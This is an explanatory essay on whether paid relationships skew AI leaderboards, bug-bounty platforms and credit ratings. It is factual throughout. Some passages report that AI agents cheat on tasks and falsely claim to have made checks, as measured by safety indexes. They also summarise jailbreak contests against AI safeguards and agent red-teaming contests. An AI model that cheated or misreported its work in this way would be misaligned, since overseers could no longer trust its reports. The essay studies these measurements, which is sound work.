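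For December 2026, Kalshi and Polymarket both use the ranking without style control, so voters' taste for long, heavily formatted answers counts in full. Kalshi checks the ranking at 10 a.m. New York time on 31 December, and Polymarket checks at noon. If models tie in rank, both markets compare Arena scores, and Polymarket includes the digits that Arena rounds off. A difference far smaller than the margin of error can therefore decide the entire payout. A false lead would still pay out if Arena corrected it the next day.

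Polymarket's contract covers companies, while Kalshi's covers individual models. On 24 November, Google had the top three models, with Gemini 4 Carbon 11 points ahead of Argon and 16 ahead of Neon. A bet on Google would win if any of the three finished first, so Google's backers had several chances to get lucky, much like the developers in Hays and colleagues' model.

Polymarket has also offered contracts on the score at which the next Claude Mythos model would enter the ranking. Polymarket Explorer lists thresholds from 1520 to 1550 points, with $75,000 to $189,000 traded on each. These bets are a temptation for insiders. Arena gives developers the results of private tests before release, so staff at Arena or the developer could know roughly what a model will score before the public does.

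The documented suspicions of insider trading concern information other than rankings. The Information's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* (2025) describes four accounts that together made more than $13,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a model by 13 December 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 two days before the deadline. The winners may have had inside information or guessed well.

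US authorities have criminally charged a Google engineer with using inside information about what people searched for on Google to make more than $1 million on Polymarket, according to ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M on Polymarket* (2026). In September, the engineer's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). The case doesn't involve Arena's ranking.

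An anonymous internet user claimed to have made thousands of dollars by manipulating Arena's votes to win bets. LMArena replied that its defences would have filtered out such votes, but it doesn't seem to have said whether it found this user's votes. Nobody has publicly proved that anyone manipulated the votes to win a bet, and outsiders can't settle the matter without the full voting records, which Arena keeps private.

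## Do companies that sell data and tests to AI developers rank them fairly?

Arena's ranking depends on the votes of strangers, and outsiders can inspect a sample of those votes. Several companies that sell training data to model developers also publish rankings, but they write the questions themselves, keep most of them secret, and often have their own experts set the marking standards. Readers therefore have to trust a company that sells to some of the developers it ranks.

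Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, argue that a company selling both training data and tests may favour its customers without meaning to and without leaking any test questions. The company pays experts to write example answers, and a developer trains its model to imitate them. The model picks up the experts' habits, such as how much detail they give and how they organise an explanation. The company then asks people from the same pool to judge models on a secret test. They tend to prefer answers like those they would have written, so the customer's model scores higher than a rival trained on other data.

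This can happen only where judges have some room for taste and one company's experts have different tastes from another's. Taste matters a lot in judging a short story, but very little in judging a maths problem with one numerical answer.

Bansal and Maini also mention cruder possibilities. The secret questions may resemble the training data the company sold, or the company may choose tasks that suit a client. Both would involve carelessness or intent, so the case of an honest company is more interesting.

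### A simulation with two artificial data companies

To estimate the effect, Bansal and Maini had GPT-4o play the staff of one imaginary data company and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the staff of another. They chose these models because their Arena scores were nearly equal. Each model wrote answers to 10,000 instructions. The researchers trained model A on GPT-4o's answers and model B on Claude's, then had both answer 805 new questions. GPT-4o and Claude judged those answers.

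| Judge | Preferred A | Preferred B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 (51%) | 396 (49%) |
| Claude | 314 (39%) | 489 (61%) |

Changing the judge moved A's win rate by 12 percentage points, far more than chance would explain. On the researchers' rating scale, A led B by 7 points with GPT-4o as judge and trailed B by 81 points with Claude.

Bansal and Maini also report a "self-bias" of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude. Both figures come from the same gap of 93 votes, divided by different totals, so they can't show which judge was more biased. If A and B were equally good, almost all the bias was Claude's. If B deserved to win 55% of the time, each judge favoured its own student model by about six percentage points. The experiment had no independent judge to establish how often B deserved to win.

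It is also only indirect evidence about people. A language model's preferences are fairly consistent, while a data company employs many annotators, who may disagree with each other and may also work for its competitors. Developers also mix data from several sources, whereas A and B were each trained on data from only one. The effect in real rankings is therefore probably smaller than 12 points, though a company's written guidelines could make its annotators' styles more alike.

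### Scale AI before and after Meta's investment

Scale AI started its SEAL leaderboards in May 2024 with secret tests of coding, maths, instruction-following and several languages. As safeguards, Scale paid for the tests itself, checked its experts' qualifications and planned to have outside organisations review its work (Scale AI, *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards*, 2024).

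Scale also had to deal with a leak that is hard to avoid. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that an operator has to send its questions to the developer's servers to get answers, and the developer can keep a copy. Scale therefore admitted a model by default only the first time its developer encountered a set of questions. It could make exceptions for major launches, but would show those models in grey with a warning. Scale deserves some credit for this rule, which was costly because it had to keep writing new questions.

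The rule doesn't address shared tastes, because Bansal and Maini's argument applies even if a developer hasn't seen any of the questions. They note that Scale's website named OpenAI and Cohere as customers while Scale was ranking their models. They suggest that operators publish a "Financial Incentive Statement" and separate the staff who sell data from those who run tests.

Truong and colleagues favor keeping a test's questions secret but publishing its design, including what it measures and the evidence that it does so. They rate the openness of SEAL's design as low to moderate. They consider the US standards agency NIST a better example, since it tests face recognition systems on secret images and has no commercial stake in the results.

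In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale for a 49% stake. The shares carry no votes and Scale remained a separate company, according to the *Scale AI* article on Kris Yotam's wiki, a copy of Wikipedia's. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left for a senior job at Meta. Customers soon began to leave too. Sacra's *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus* reports that Google, which had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale that year, pulled back. Sacra attributes the departures mainly to fear of exposing trade secrets, since data suppliers see unreleased models' answers and developers' plans. The departures aren't evidence that anyone had lost trust in Scale's rankings.

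Scale launched its vote-based ranking, SEAL Showdown, three months after the deal. In *Introducing SEAL Showdown*, Gu (2025) promises that Scale will never sell or share data from the past 60 days that comes "from the same distribution as the live leaderboard". This should stop developers from training on current questions. It protects less against developers using older data to learn what voters like, because tastes in length or tone probably change little in 60 days.

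Gu's post doesn't mention Meta's stake in Scale. The results it highlights put models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in first place, and none from Meta. This is only weak evidence against crude favouritism, because the public version of Maverick had ranked 32nd on Arena that April and readers would have been suspicious if Scale had put a Meta model first. Raising a Meta model from, say, 15th place to 11th would be much harder to notice.

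### FrontierMath and OpenAI

Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, runs FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems. A program checks the answers, so judges' tastes hardly affect the scores. FrontierMath caused controversy over access because OpenAI had paid for most of the problems and Epoch didn't disclose this in its first announcement, in November 2024.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* reports that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was preparing as a separate check. Epoch may test any model and publish the result, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before announcing the benchmark in November and received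 shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems didn't know that OpenAI was funding the work.

In a reply under the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch acknowledged that it should have insisted on being open with those mathematicians. It added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. Outsiders can't check a verbal promise, but comparing scores on the held-out problems with scores on the rest could reveal signs of training. If OpenAI had trained on the solutions it had, its models should do better on the matching problems than on the held-out ones.

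| Model and problems | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where Epoch held them out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 (the hardest) | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

The Tier 4 results are the opposite of what a leak would produce. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* concludes that there is "no evidence of over-fitting" in GPT-5.2 Pro. On the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro scored ten points higher on problems whose solutions OpenAI had, but Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes neither this difference nor the model's Tier 4 difference as statistically significant. With only 53 held-out problems in the easier tiers, the 95% interval runs from roughly 5 points worse to 25 points better, so the result is compatible with both no advantage and quite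 a large one.

The held-out Tier 4 problems may also be easier, which could hide a modest benefit from access. Epoch could check this by testing a rival's model on the same two groups of problems. If a Google model also did much better on the held-out problems, their lower difficulty would explain the gap, and Epoch could subtract the Google model's gap from OpenAI's.

Epoch has also published a poor result for a developer that paid it. xAI paid Epoch for testing Grok 4 and provided computing credits. Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4, or one problem in 48, though connection errors affected eight of the others. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* discloses the payment next to the score and notes that Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement. One case can't establish a pattern, but operators who want readers' trust could easily provide this kind of evidence.

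Epoch AI gets most of its money from donors. Epoch's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant from the philanthropic group Coefficient Giving in October 2026, along with paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. It also says that Epoch considers whether it will have full editorial control before accepting a project. A non-profit with this much donor support can more easily afford to lose a developer's contract than a start-up whose revenue all comes from developers.

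Ordinary mistakes have been a bigger problem for FrontierMath than any demonstrated favouritism. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a new version released in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Its list of paid projects for 2026 includes a "FrontierMath Data Audit" for OpenAI, so a developer with an interest in the scores paid for some of the checking. Without that money, the errors might have lasted longer.

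### Other companies that sell data or tests

The table compares the best-documented cases. Every operator has to send a model questions to test it, so the fourth column lists only what developers can get in other ways.

| Ranking | Who pays for it | Who owns or supplies the questions | Who else can see them | What the operator discloses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL, 2024 | Scale AI | Scale AI | Nobody, by policy | Method; names of some customers |
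| SEAL Showdown | Scale AI | Users of Scale's chat app | Possibly buyers, after 60 days | Method; the launch post omits Meta's stake |
| FrontierMath | Mainly OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, for most problems; everyone, for 12 | Funding, access and larger paid projects |
| APEX | Mercor | Mercor | Everyone, for a sample | That the same expert network builds data for sale |
| Hemingway-bench | Surge AI | Surge AI | Not stated | That the judges come from its own platform |
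| Design Arena | Developers, by buying evaluations and data | Users | Buyers of preference data | Ranking data, for approved applicants |

Mercor's AI Productivity Index, or APEX, tests models on professional work such as banking, consulting, law and medicine. A language model grades the answers against checklists that experts have written. In *The AI Productivity Index*, Mercor says the full set of tasks stays private and offers to license developers more than 50,000 other tasks "built by the same expert network". Bansal and Maini warn about this kind of overlap, which Mercor presents as a selling point.

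Checklists leave less room for taste than asking a judge which answer is better. But experts decide what goes on a checklist, and a developer that buys thousands of their tasks can learn what they expect. Mercor (2025) gave everyone a smaller version of this advantage in a December 2025 post, releasing 100 cases by the same experts for anyone to train on. For Mercor's test of AI agents, Richards, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) published all 480 tasks with the marking criteria and model solutions, so outsiders can rerun the test, but developers can also train on it. Mercor's current page for that test, however, describes a private full set with an open subset.

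Surge AI's Hemingway-bench, which ranks models on their writing, fits Bansal and Maini's argument best. Surge chose the judges from professional writers on its own platform who had scored well there for both writing and evaluating writing. They may well be better judges than casual voters. Surge gives the example of a story in which a character sits down in a diner booth but later falls out of a chair, an inconsistency that a hurried reader could miss. But the judges' high scores also mean that they have learned to meet Surge's standards, and Surge sells data made to those standards. Surge's maths test, Riemann-bench, is less open to this objection because two independent experts verified every problem by solving it from scratch.

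Surge has had contracts with almost every leading developer, according to Contrary Research's *Surge AI*, an investor's profile of the company. If all of them train on Surge's data, preferences shared by that data and Surge's tests raise all their scores, and change their ranking only to the extent that some buy more of it than others. Newcomers and developers that produce their own data are the most likely to rank lower as a result.

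Data sellers also have a reason to make every model look weak, because they can sell data to fix the weaknesses they find. Surge advertises that all the leading models scored below 40% on Riemann-bench when they were first released. Next to its APEX results, Mercor invites developers to ask for a "loss analysis", a study of where their model fails. Scale sells a testing platform that flags where more training data would help. These companies have an incentive to test skills that models lack and their own experts can teach. The order of the models may still be right, but readers could underestimate what AI can do in general.

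Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* argues that Arena has more to lose from suspicion of bias than Surge or Mercor, because its ranking is the core of its business, while theirs help to sell something else. That is reasonable, but Surge and Mercor would also risk offending some very large customers if they were caught favouring others.

Design Arena depends heavily on a few customers. Sacra estimates that with about ten employees, it reached $60 million in annualised revenue in July 2026, mostly from a small number of developers. Losing one or two of them could cut revenue materially, Sacra warns. Design Arena's users see four unnamed designs for the same request and rank them by choosing between two at a time. Sacra also reports that a model needs around 200 comparisons before Design Arena treats its score as reliable. The standard error at that point is still about 25 rating points,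 so a small favour to a developer could not be told apart from an honest mistake.

The argument about shared annotators applies less to Artificial Analysis and Vals AI, which tests models on legal and financial work, because both mainly sell evaluations and information about models. Their incentives depend more on who buys their services. Artificial Analysis sells companies data on models' quality, cost and speed through a product called Optima, and a customer that chooses a model from this data loses money if the scores are wrong. Such subscriptions should reward accuracy better than tests that developers commission or indexes that they sponsor. Readers could weigh these incentives if both companies published how much of their revenue comes from the developers they rank.

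### Who funds the tests that developers cite?

Developers publish many evaluations in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traces every evaluation in 75 of these cards to the organisation that ran it and that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. The same few outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some of them receive money from developers they help to evaluate. The outside evaluators' funding comes from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is more concentrated than would be expected by chance.

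The map covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, so it may miss some payments. It also shows who paid, but not whether paying made a result more favourable. The 68% still matters for judging commercial operators, because a reader who dismisses every evaluator with developers as customers will mostly be left with tests that developers ran on their own models, where the conflict of interest is greater.

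Outside evaluators that refuse developers' money often still depend on them for access to unreleased models. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that developers control the terms either way and that independent evaluation now relies on their goodwill. An evaluator could therefore have good reason to be lenient with a developer that has never paid it.

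### Safety scores from companies that sell related services

Safety rankings are harder to check than maths scores because someone has to decide what counts as bad behaviour. Arena's Alignment Index of October 2026 covers 27 models and 90,000 sessions. An AI judge looks for behaviour such as an agent claiming to have made checks that it never made, and people review the judge's work.

That is more than 3,000 sessions per model on average, so chance should move a rate of 5% by less than half a percentage point. Errors by the judge could matter much more. Suppose two agents each mislead users in 6% of sessions, but the judge catches 90% of cases from one and only 60% from the other, which writes more convincingly. The index would show rates of 5.4% and 3.6%, and the more convincing agent would look safer.

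An outsider could find the problem by rechecking a random sample of sessions from each model, but the sessions contain users' own work, which Arena can't simply publish. A more practical option is for Arena to report how often human reviewers overruled the judge for each model, including in sessions where the judge found nothing wrong. Arena sells evaluations to some of the developers in the index. But it also tells the public that these customers' agents mislead people, which is unlikely to please them and counts somewhat in Arena's favour.

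Gray Swan, a start-up that sells security testing and protection for AI systems, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in early December 2026. Among other things, the tracker measures how often an agent cheats on its task across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8% of runs, compared with 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

Small differences between these rates depend heavily on the choice of scenarios. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4% if each scenario had the same number of runs. Replacing that scenario could bring its rate down to zero, however many runs Gray Swan had done. The gap between Grok and the leaders is much too large to come from a single scenario.

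Gray Swan can benefit from either kind of result, since alarming ones help it sell protection and good ones please developers that might buy its tests. Zico Kolter, one of its founders, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and an OpenAI model came first. The connection alone doesn't make the score wrong. Gray Swan could have another evaluator rerun the scenarios to check the result without making the scenarios public.

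### What a direct test would need

Epoch's held-out problems come closest to directly testing whether paying developers get better scores. But they test only whether one funder gained from seeing solutions, so they can't show whether customers in general rank higher than equally good non-customers. Bansal and Maini's experiment can't show this either, because it had no customers.

A simple comparison of the two groups' scores would be misleading, because successful developers can afford to buy more data and the data may improve their models. To hold quality constant, researchers could take the answers that models gave on a test such as Hemingway-bench, remove the models' names, and have writers from Surge and from a competitor judge the same pairs. If each company's writers preferred models trained on their own company's data, the quality of the answers couldn't explain the difference. If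 both teams judged 800 pairs, a shift of about five percentage points in the win rate would be unlikely to arise by chance. This would repeat Bansal and Maini's experiment with people in place of language models.

Researchers could also compare Google's and OpenAI's scores on SEAL with their scores on similar outside tests, before and after the two companies pulled back from Scale in 2025. Deliberate favours should stop soon after a contract ends, while an advantage from shared tastes should fade more slowly, as developers release models trained on other data. The timing could help separate the two causes, although Scale also changed its tests over the same period and only a few models would be available for comparison.

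Both studies would require records of which developers bought what and when, which companies usually treat as confidential. A list of customers wouldn't be enough, because a supplier like Surge has worked with nearly every leading developer, so there are hardly any non-customers to compare them with. Researchers would have to compare large buyers with small ones, so they would need to know how much each developer bought.

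## Do bounty platforms reward real flaws or the number of reports?

An organisation that receives a report of a security flaw can try to reproduce the flaw, which tests accuracy more reliably than a vote or an expert's taste. But checking takes skilled labour, which somebody has to pay for even when the flaw doesn't exist.

### What happens to a report

*The Simple Economics of an External Shock* (Zrahia, Gandal and colleagues, 2022) describes how Bugcrowd, HackerOne's main competitor, handles reports. A researcher submits a description of the flaw with a priority, from P1 for critical flaws to P5 for minor weaknesses that the customer may never fix. Bugcrowd's engineers then check and sort the report, a step called triage. To pass, the flaw must be real, new, within the programme's scope and reproducible from the steps given. Reports that pass go to the customer, who decides whether to accept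 them.

According to Bugcrowd's *Frequently Asked Questions*, bounties come from a pool that the customer funds at the start. A researcher who wasn't the first to report a flaw usually gets only points, which help win invitations to private programmes. A researcher who submits an invalid report gets nothing. The platform may still earn money from that report, depending on how the platform charges.

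### What the platforms charge

HackerOne's fees used to be easy to look up. In 2016, it charged customers a fee equal to 20% of each bounty (HackerOne, 2016). In 2024, the default fee was still 20%, though individual contracts could differ (HackerOne, 2024). The terms it introduced in May 2026 contain no default percentage and refer customers to their own contracts (HackerOne, 2026).

HackerOne lists a price of $500,000 for 12 months on AWS Marketplace, Amazon's software store, plus a "rewards overage fee" of one cent per unit, without defining the unit. Customers can negotiate, so few may pay exactly this. The overage fee suggests that HackerOne still earns more from some customers when bounties rise, but outsiders can't work out how much.

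Bugcrowd gives prices for its bounty programmes only on request. It promises researchers 100% of the bounties they earn, but it could still charge customers a percentage on top. It does publish prices for small disclosure programmes, which invite reports and reward researchers with points. AWS Marketplace's *Crowdsourced Security Platform for Pen Testing, Bug Bounty, and More* lists these prices by the number of reports covered. YesWeHack, a European platform, also charges the British public sector by volume when it does the triage (*Pricing*, 2025). By contrast, Bugbop, a small platform, earns a fee only when a customer pays a bounty (*Pricing Change*, 2025).

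| Platform and service | Published price | What increases its income |
|---|---|---|
| HackerOne, terms of 2016 and 2024 | 20% of each bounty by default | Accepted reports and larger bounties |
| HackerOne, terms of 2026 | Set in each contract | Not public |
| Bugcrowd, bounty programmes | On request | Not public |
| Bugcrowd, disclosure programmes | $3,588 a year for 15 reports, $11,988 for 75 | Reports, valid or not |
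| YesWeHack, with triage | From £27,000 a year for 100 reports to £380,000 for 5,000; no commission | Reports, valid or not |
| Bugbop | 15% of each bounty, no subscription | Accepted reports and larger bounties |

When a platform takes a percentage of each bounty, its income depends on flaws that a customer has accepted and paid for. The platform earns more if its engineers overstate how serious a flaw is, but the customer can see the evidence and wants to pay less.

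Charging per report ties a platform's income to volume. A platform that sells a quota of 1,000 reports earns the same whether 50 or 500 of them are real, and a customer who receives many invalid reports may have to buy a larger quota. But the platform has to check every report, so invalid reports are profitable only if the larger quota brings in more than the extra checking costs.

With a flat subscription, invalid reports only add to the platform's costs. HackerOne's 2026 terms limit that risk by letting the company charge extra for unusually heavy use, after giving notice. Subscriptions can still reward activity indirectly, because customers who receive no reports may cancel. Bugbop quotes one customer who was paying $1,000 to $2,000 a month and "not even getting reports". A lack of reports may mean that the software is secure or that nobody skilled has looked at it, and the customer can't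 easily tell which.

### Why finders send unchecked reports

Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags (2016), in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*, model a finder who spends t hours looking for possible flaws and v hours checking them. D(t) is the number of possible flaws found, Φ is the share that are real, b is the average bounty, and W is what an hour of the finder's time is worth. The finder's gain is

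b × Φ × D(t) − W × (t + v)

In the model, time spent checking only reduces the finder's payoff. A finder who reports everything collects a bounty for every real flaw, so checking earns nothing extra and the best choice is not to check at all (v = 0). The organisation then has to process all the reports. Competition to report first, which the model leaves out, should make the problem worse, because a finder who spends a day confirming a flaw may lose the bounty to someone who reported it unchecked.

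HackerOne responded to the problem by giving its customers two tools. One admits only finders with a high enough ratio of valid to invalid reports, and the other caps how many reports a finder can send in a given period. Laszka and colleagues propose a third rule, under which the organisation deducts a charge from the finder's bounties for each invalid report. They compare the rules in an example where a fifth of possible flaws are real, a valid report is worth 10 units to the organisation, and processing any report costs it 1 unit.

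| Rule | Organisation's gain if all finders check equally well | Gain if some are worse at checking |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum share of valid reports | 70% | 31% |
| Cap on the number of reports | 55% | 13% |
| Charge for invalid reports | 69% | 52% |

The charge does best with a mixed group of finders because each can decide how much checking is worthwhile, whereas a minimum share requires the same accuracy from everyone. The cap is the riskiest rule, since setting it slightly too low also discourages finders from looking for real flaws.

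A validity requirement that suits the organisation may not suit the platform. In the model's solution for the 70% case, where at least 74% of each finder's reports must be valid, invalid reports fall by 93%, but the number of real flaws reported also falls, by 24%, because each one takes more work. A platform that takes a percentage of bounties would therefore lose about a quarter of that income, while one that charges per report would lose 80% of the reports it charges for. Either could recover the lost income by attracting customers who had been put off by invalid reports, but the platform charging per report would have much more to recover.

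Even a small charge for invalid reports can change a finder's behaviour. Suppose an unchecked report has a 5% chance of earning $500. It is worth $25 on average, good pay for a few minutes' work. A charge of $27 for each invalid report would turn that into a small loss. But if the charge is deducted from bounties, the platform can't collect it from people who have never earned one and open a new account after each rejection. Requiring a deposit would solve this, but it would also put off honest beginners.

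### How many reports are real

According to Laszka and colleagues, HackerOne reported that 54% of submissions were invalid before it began to tackle the problem in 2015, and around 25% afterwards. On Bugcrowd's public programmes, 34.5% were invalid between January 2013 and June 2015. These are the platforms' own counts, and the two platforms may define "invalid" differently.

Bugcrowd later gave Zrahia and colleagues its internal records, including those of private programmes. The figures below, for March to May of each year, show what happened when the pandemic suddenly left many researchers with spare time. The last column is estimated from the share of valid reports that earned money.

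| Year | Reports | Valid reports, including duplicates | Valid share | Paid reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 21,157 | 9,525 | 45% | about 3,500 |
| 2020 | 53,098 | 25,864 | 49% | about 4,100 |
| 2021 | 30,955 | 10,195 | 33% | about 3,700 |

Reports rose by 151% in 2020, but paid reports rose by only about a fifth. The share of valid reports went up slightly, but the newcomers were mostly finding flaws that someone else had already reported. Some unpaid reports went to programmes that offer only points, so the last column understates the number of new flaws. Even so, a platform that advertised its 2020 report volume would have greatly exaggerated the increase in new flaws found.

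A programme's cost is also hard to estimate from the number of reports unless the share of valid reports is known. Suppose two programmes each find 50 real flaws, one from 1,000 reports and the other from 200. If each report takes half an hour to check and each real flaw earns a $1,000 bounty, both programmes pay $50,000 in bounties, but the first spends 500 hours checking reports and the second spends 100.

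| | 1,000 reports, 5% valid | 200 reports, 25% valid |
|---|---|---|
| Real flaws | 50 | 50 |
| Time spent checking | 500 hours | 100 hours |
| Checking per real flaw | 10 hours | 2 hours |
| Platform's income from a 20% commission | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| YesWeHack licence that covers the reports | £95,000 | £49,000 |

The two programmes have made their customers equally safe, but the first needs five times as much checking. The platform earns no extra commission from the noise. It does earn almost twice as much in licence fees from the noisy programme, though part of that pays for the extra work.

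### Machine-written reports

Anyone can now ask a chatbot to look for a weakness in a program and get a confidently worded, well-formatted report in minutes. Confirming that the weakness exists still takes time, so finders have a stronger reason to skip that step than they did in 2016.

The best-known project harmed by invalid reports is curl, a free data-transfer tool that a small team maintains and a vast number of devices use. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that only about 5% of that year's reports had been genuine vulnerabilities. He estimated that about 20% of all reports were obvious AI "slop". Most of the invalid reports were therefore not obviously machine-written, although some may have been AI output that a person had edited.

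Things then got worse, and curl stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026. In etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties*, Stenberg said the team had to slow the flood of reports "in order not to drown". In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed bounties for giving people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

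At the same time, curl moved its security reports from HackerOne to GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. daniel.haxx.se's *curl security moves again* (2026) called the move a mistake and announced a return to HackerOne within a month, but without the bounty. Because curl changed the payment and the platform together, a fall in reports in February wouldn't show which change had caused it. Reports after the return would make a better comparison with 2025, since the platform is the same and only the bounty is gone. But AI tools kept improving, which could also change the number and quality of reports.

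In an interview quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg also said he knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections in curl. People who use AI to look for flaws and then check what it finds can be very useful to maintainers. By May 2026, Anthropic was offering open-source projects access to its latest model through the Linux Foundation. Maintainers who can run such a model on their own code have little reason to pay a stranger for its unchecked output.

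In October 2026, one of HackerOne's commercial customers also wrote in an AWS Marketplace review that AI-assisted testing had greatly increased the number of reports and slowed triage, and that HackerOne was adding automatic checks. Another customer complained that triage had missed agreed deadlines by months. Two reviews are too few to establish how common these delays are, and neither gives the share of reports that were real.

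GitHub runs its bounty programme through HackerOne, and in July it announced higher pay and faster replies for researchers who consistently send good reports (GitHub, 2026). These researchers earn from $1,000 for a minor flaw to $30,000 or more for a critical one. These benefits give researchers a reason to check their work, and newcomers can still take part.

Any rule based on a finder's record depends on consistent decisions about which reports are valid. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025), a study of 9,942 published reports from 316 programmes, found that nearly identical reports could get different outcomes and that finders with better reputations did slightly better. Customers choose which reports to publish, so these may not be typical. But if the pattern holds more widely, a good record slightly improves a finder's later results, and a few unlucky rejections could keep a careful newcomer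 below the threshold.

### Contests to break AI models

Flaws in AI models are also hard to judge, so the result of a bounty depends heavily on the organiser's rules. A model may answer a dangerous question once and refuse it the next nine times, and someone has to decide whether the answer was harmful enough to count.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two tests of Anthropic's safeguards. In 2024, 183 people recruited through HackerOne spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype, for rewards of up to $15,000. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. In February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on a public version with eight questions. Four participants got past all eight, and Anthropic paid out $55,000.

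The larger number of winners in 2025 could reflect a weaker safeguard, looser rules, or both. The new rules allowed people to use a different method for each question, and only one of the four winners had a clear universal jailbreak. Anthropic had also changed the safeguard since the earlier contest because the prototype refused too many harmless requests. The number of winners and the prize money don't show how much each change mattered.

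The success rate per attempt has similar problems. Gray Swan runs public contests in which people compete to make AI agents break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on one contest in which participants made 1.8 million attacks on 22 agents, and more than 60,000 succeeded, or about 3.3%. If each attempt had an independent 3.3% chance of success, an attacker would have a 29% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 97% chance in a hundred. In follow-up tests with attacks selected from the contest, nearly all agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

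The rate also depends on who takes part. Suppose experts succeed in 10% of attempts on a model and beginners in 1%. If each group makes half the attempts, the overall rate is 5.5%. It falls to 1.9% if publicity attracts enough beginners to make 90% of the attempts, so the same model appears almost three times as safe. An organiser can therefore make models look safer by attracting the large crowd it wants.

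Judging errors also add up when there are many attempts. In a contest with 1.8 million attacks, if a judge wrongly counted 1% of the failed attacks as successes, it would add about 17,000 false successes to the total. Bounty platforms avoid some of these errors by checking reports individually, but that would be very expensive for a contest this large.

Larger prizes can bring in more reports of serious flaws even if the system being tested hasn't changed. Google received more high-value reports after it raised its bounties in July 2024, by up to 200% for the most serious flaws, according to *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025). A developer that doubles its prizes may therefore find more flaws in a safer model than a rival finds in a less safe one. Outsiders often can't examine the reported flaws, because Bugcrowd, whose customers include OpenAI, keeps reports confidential unless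 the customer agrees to publish them.

Comparisons within a single contest are more informative, because the prizes and rules are the same for every model. They can still mislead if participants choose their targets, since people who earn a prize for each success will concentrate on the models they find easiest. An organiser could assign models to participants at random, give everyone the same number of hours on each, and report how long the first success took. That would limit how often people could attack their favourite targets, so an organiser that sells attack data would have less to sell.

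## What happened when bond issuers paid for their own credit ratings?

Rating agencies have relied on fees from the borrowers they rate for about fifty years, and researchers can look up which of those borrowers later failed to repay. No one has done a similar check on AI rankings, because they are too new and their customer lists are too secret. Bonds therefore provide some of the best evidence on whether payment changes a score.

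S&P's credit ratings run from AAA, for the debt most likely to be repaid, down to D, for debt in default. Anything rated BBB− or higher is investment grade, and anything lower is junk, which many pension funds and insurers may not hold. Agencies sold their ratings to investors until Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and S&P followed in 1974. Cheap photocopying may explain the change, because it let investors pass ratings around without paying. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) quotes the economist Lawrence White's observation that the two coincided. Once issuers paid, the agencies could give investors the ratings for free. By 2008, S&P was charging companies up to 4.25 basis points (hundredths of 1%) of the amount borrowed, or $425,000 on a $1 billion bond, and was open to special terms for frequent issuers.

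### Four years in which only Moody's charged issuers

Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings before S&P did, which created something close to a natural experiment. In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them in July 1974, its ratings rose to match Moody's.

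The rise in S&P's ratings averaged about a fifth of a rating category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that it lowered issuers' interest rates by roughly 10 basis points, which saved $51,000 a year in 1974 on a bond that must have been about $51 million. A healthier economy can't easily explain the rise, because it should have raised Moody's ratings of the same bonds too. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. If S&P had decided to match Moody's for other reasons, one would expect all its ratings to have risen.

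This is the cleanest evidence that charging the rated party raises ratings. It doesn't show that the higher ratings were less accurate, since S&P may have been too strict before 1974. The effect was also small enough that most bonds would have kept the same rating.

### Better ratings for better customers

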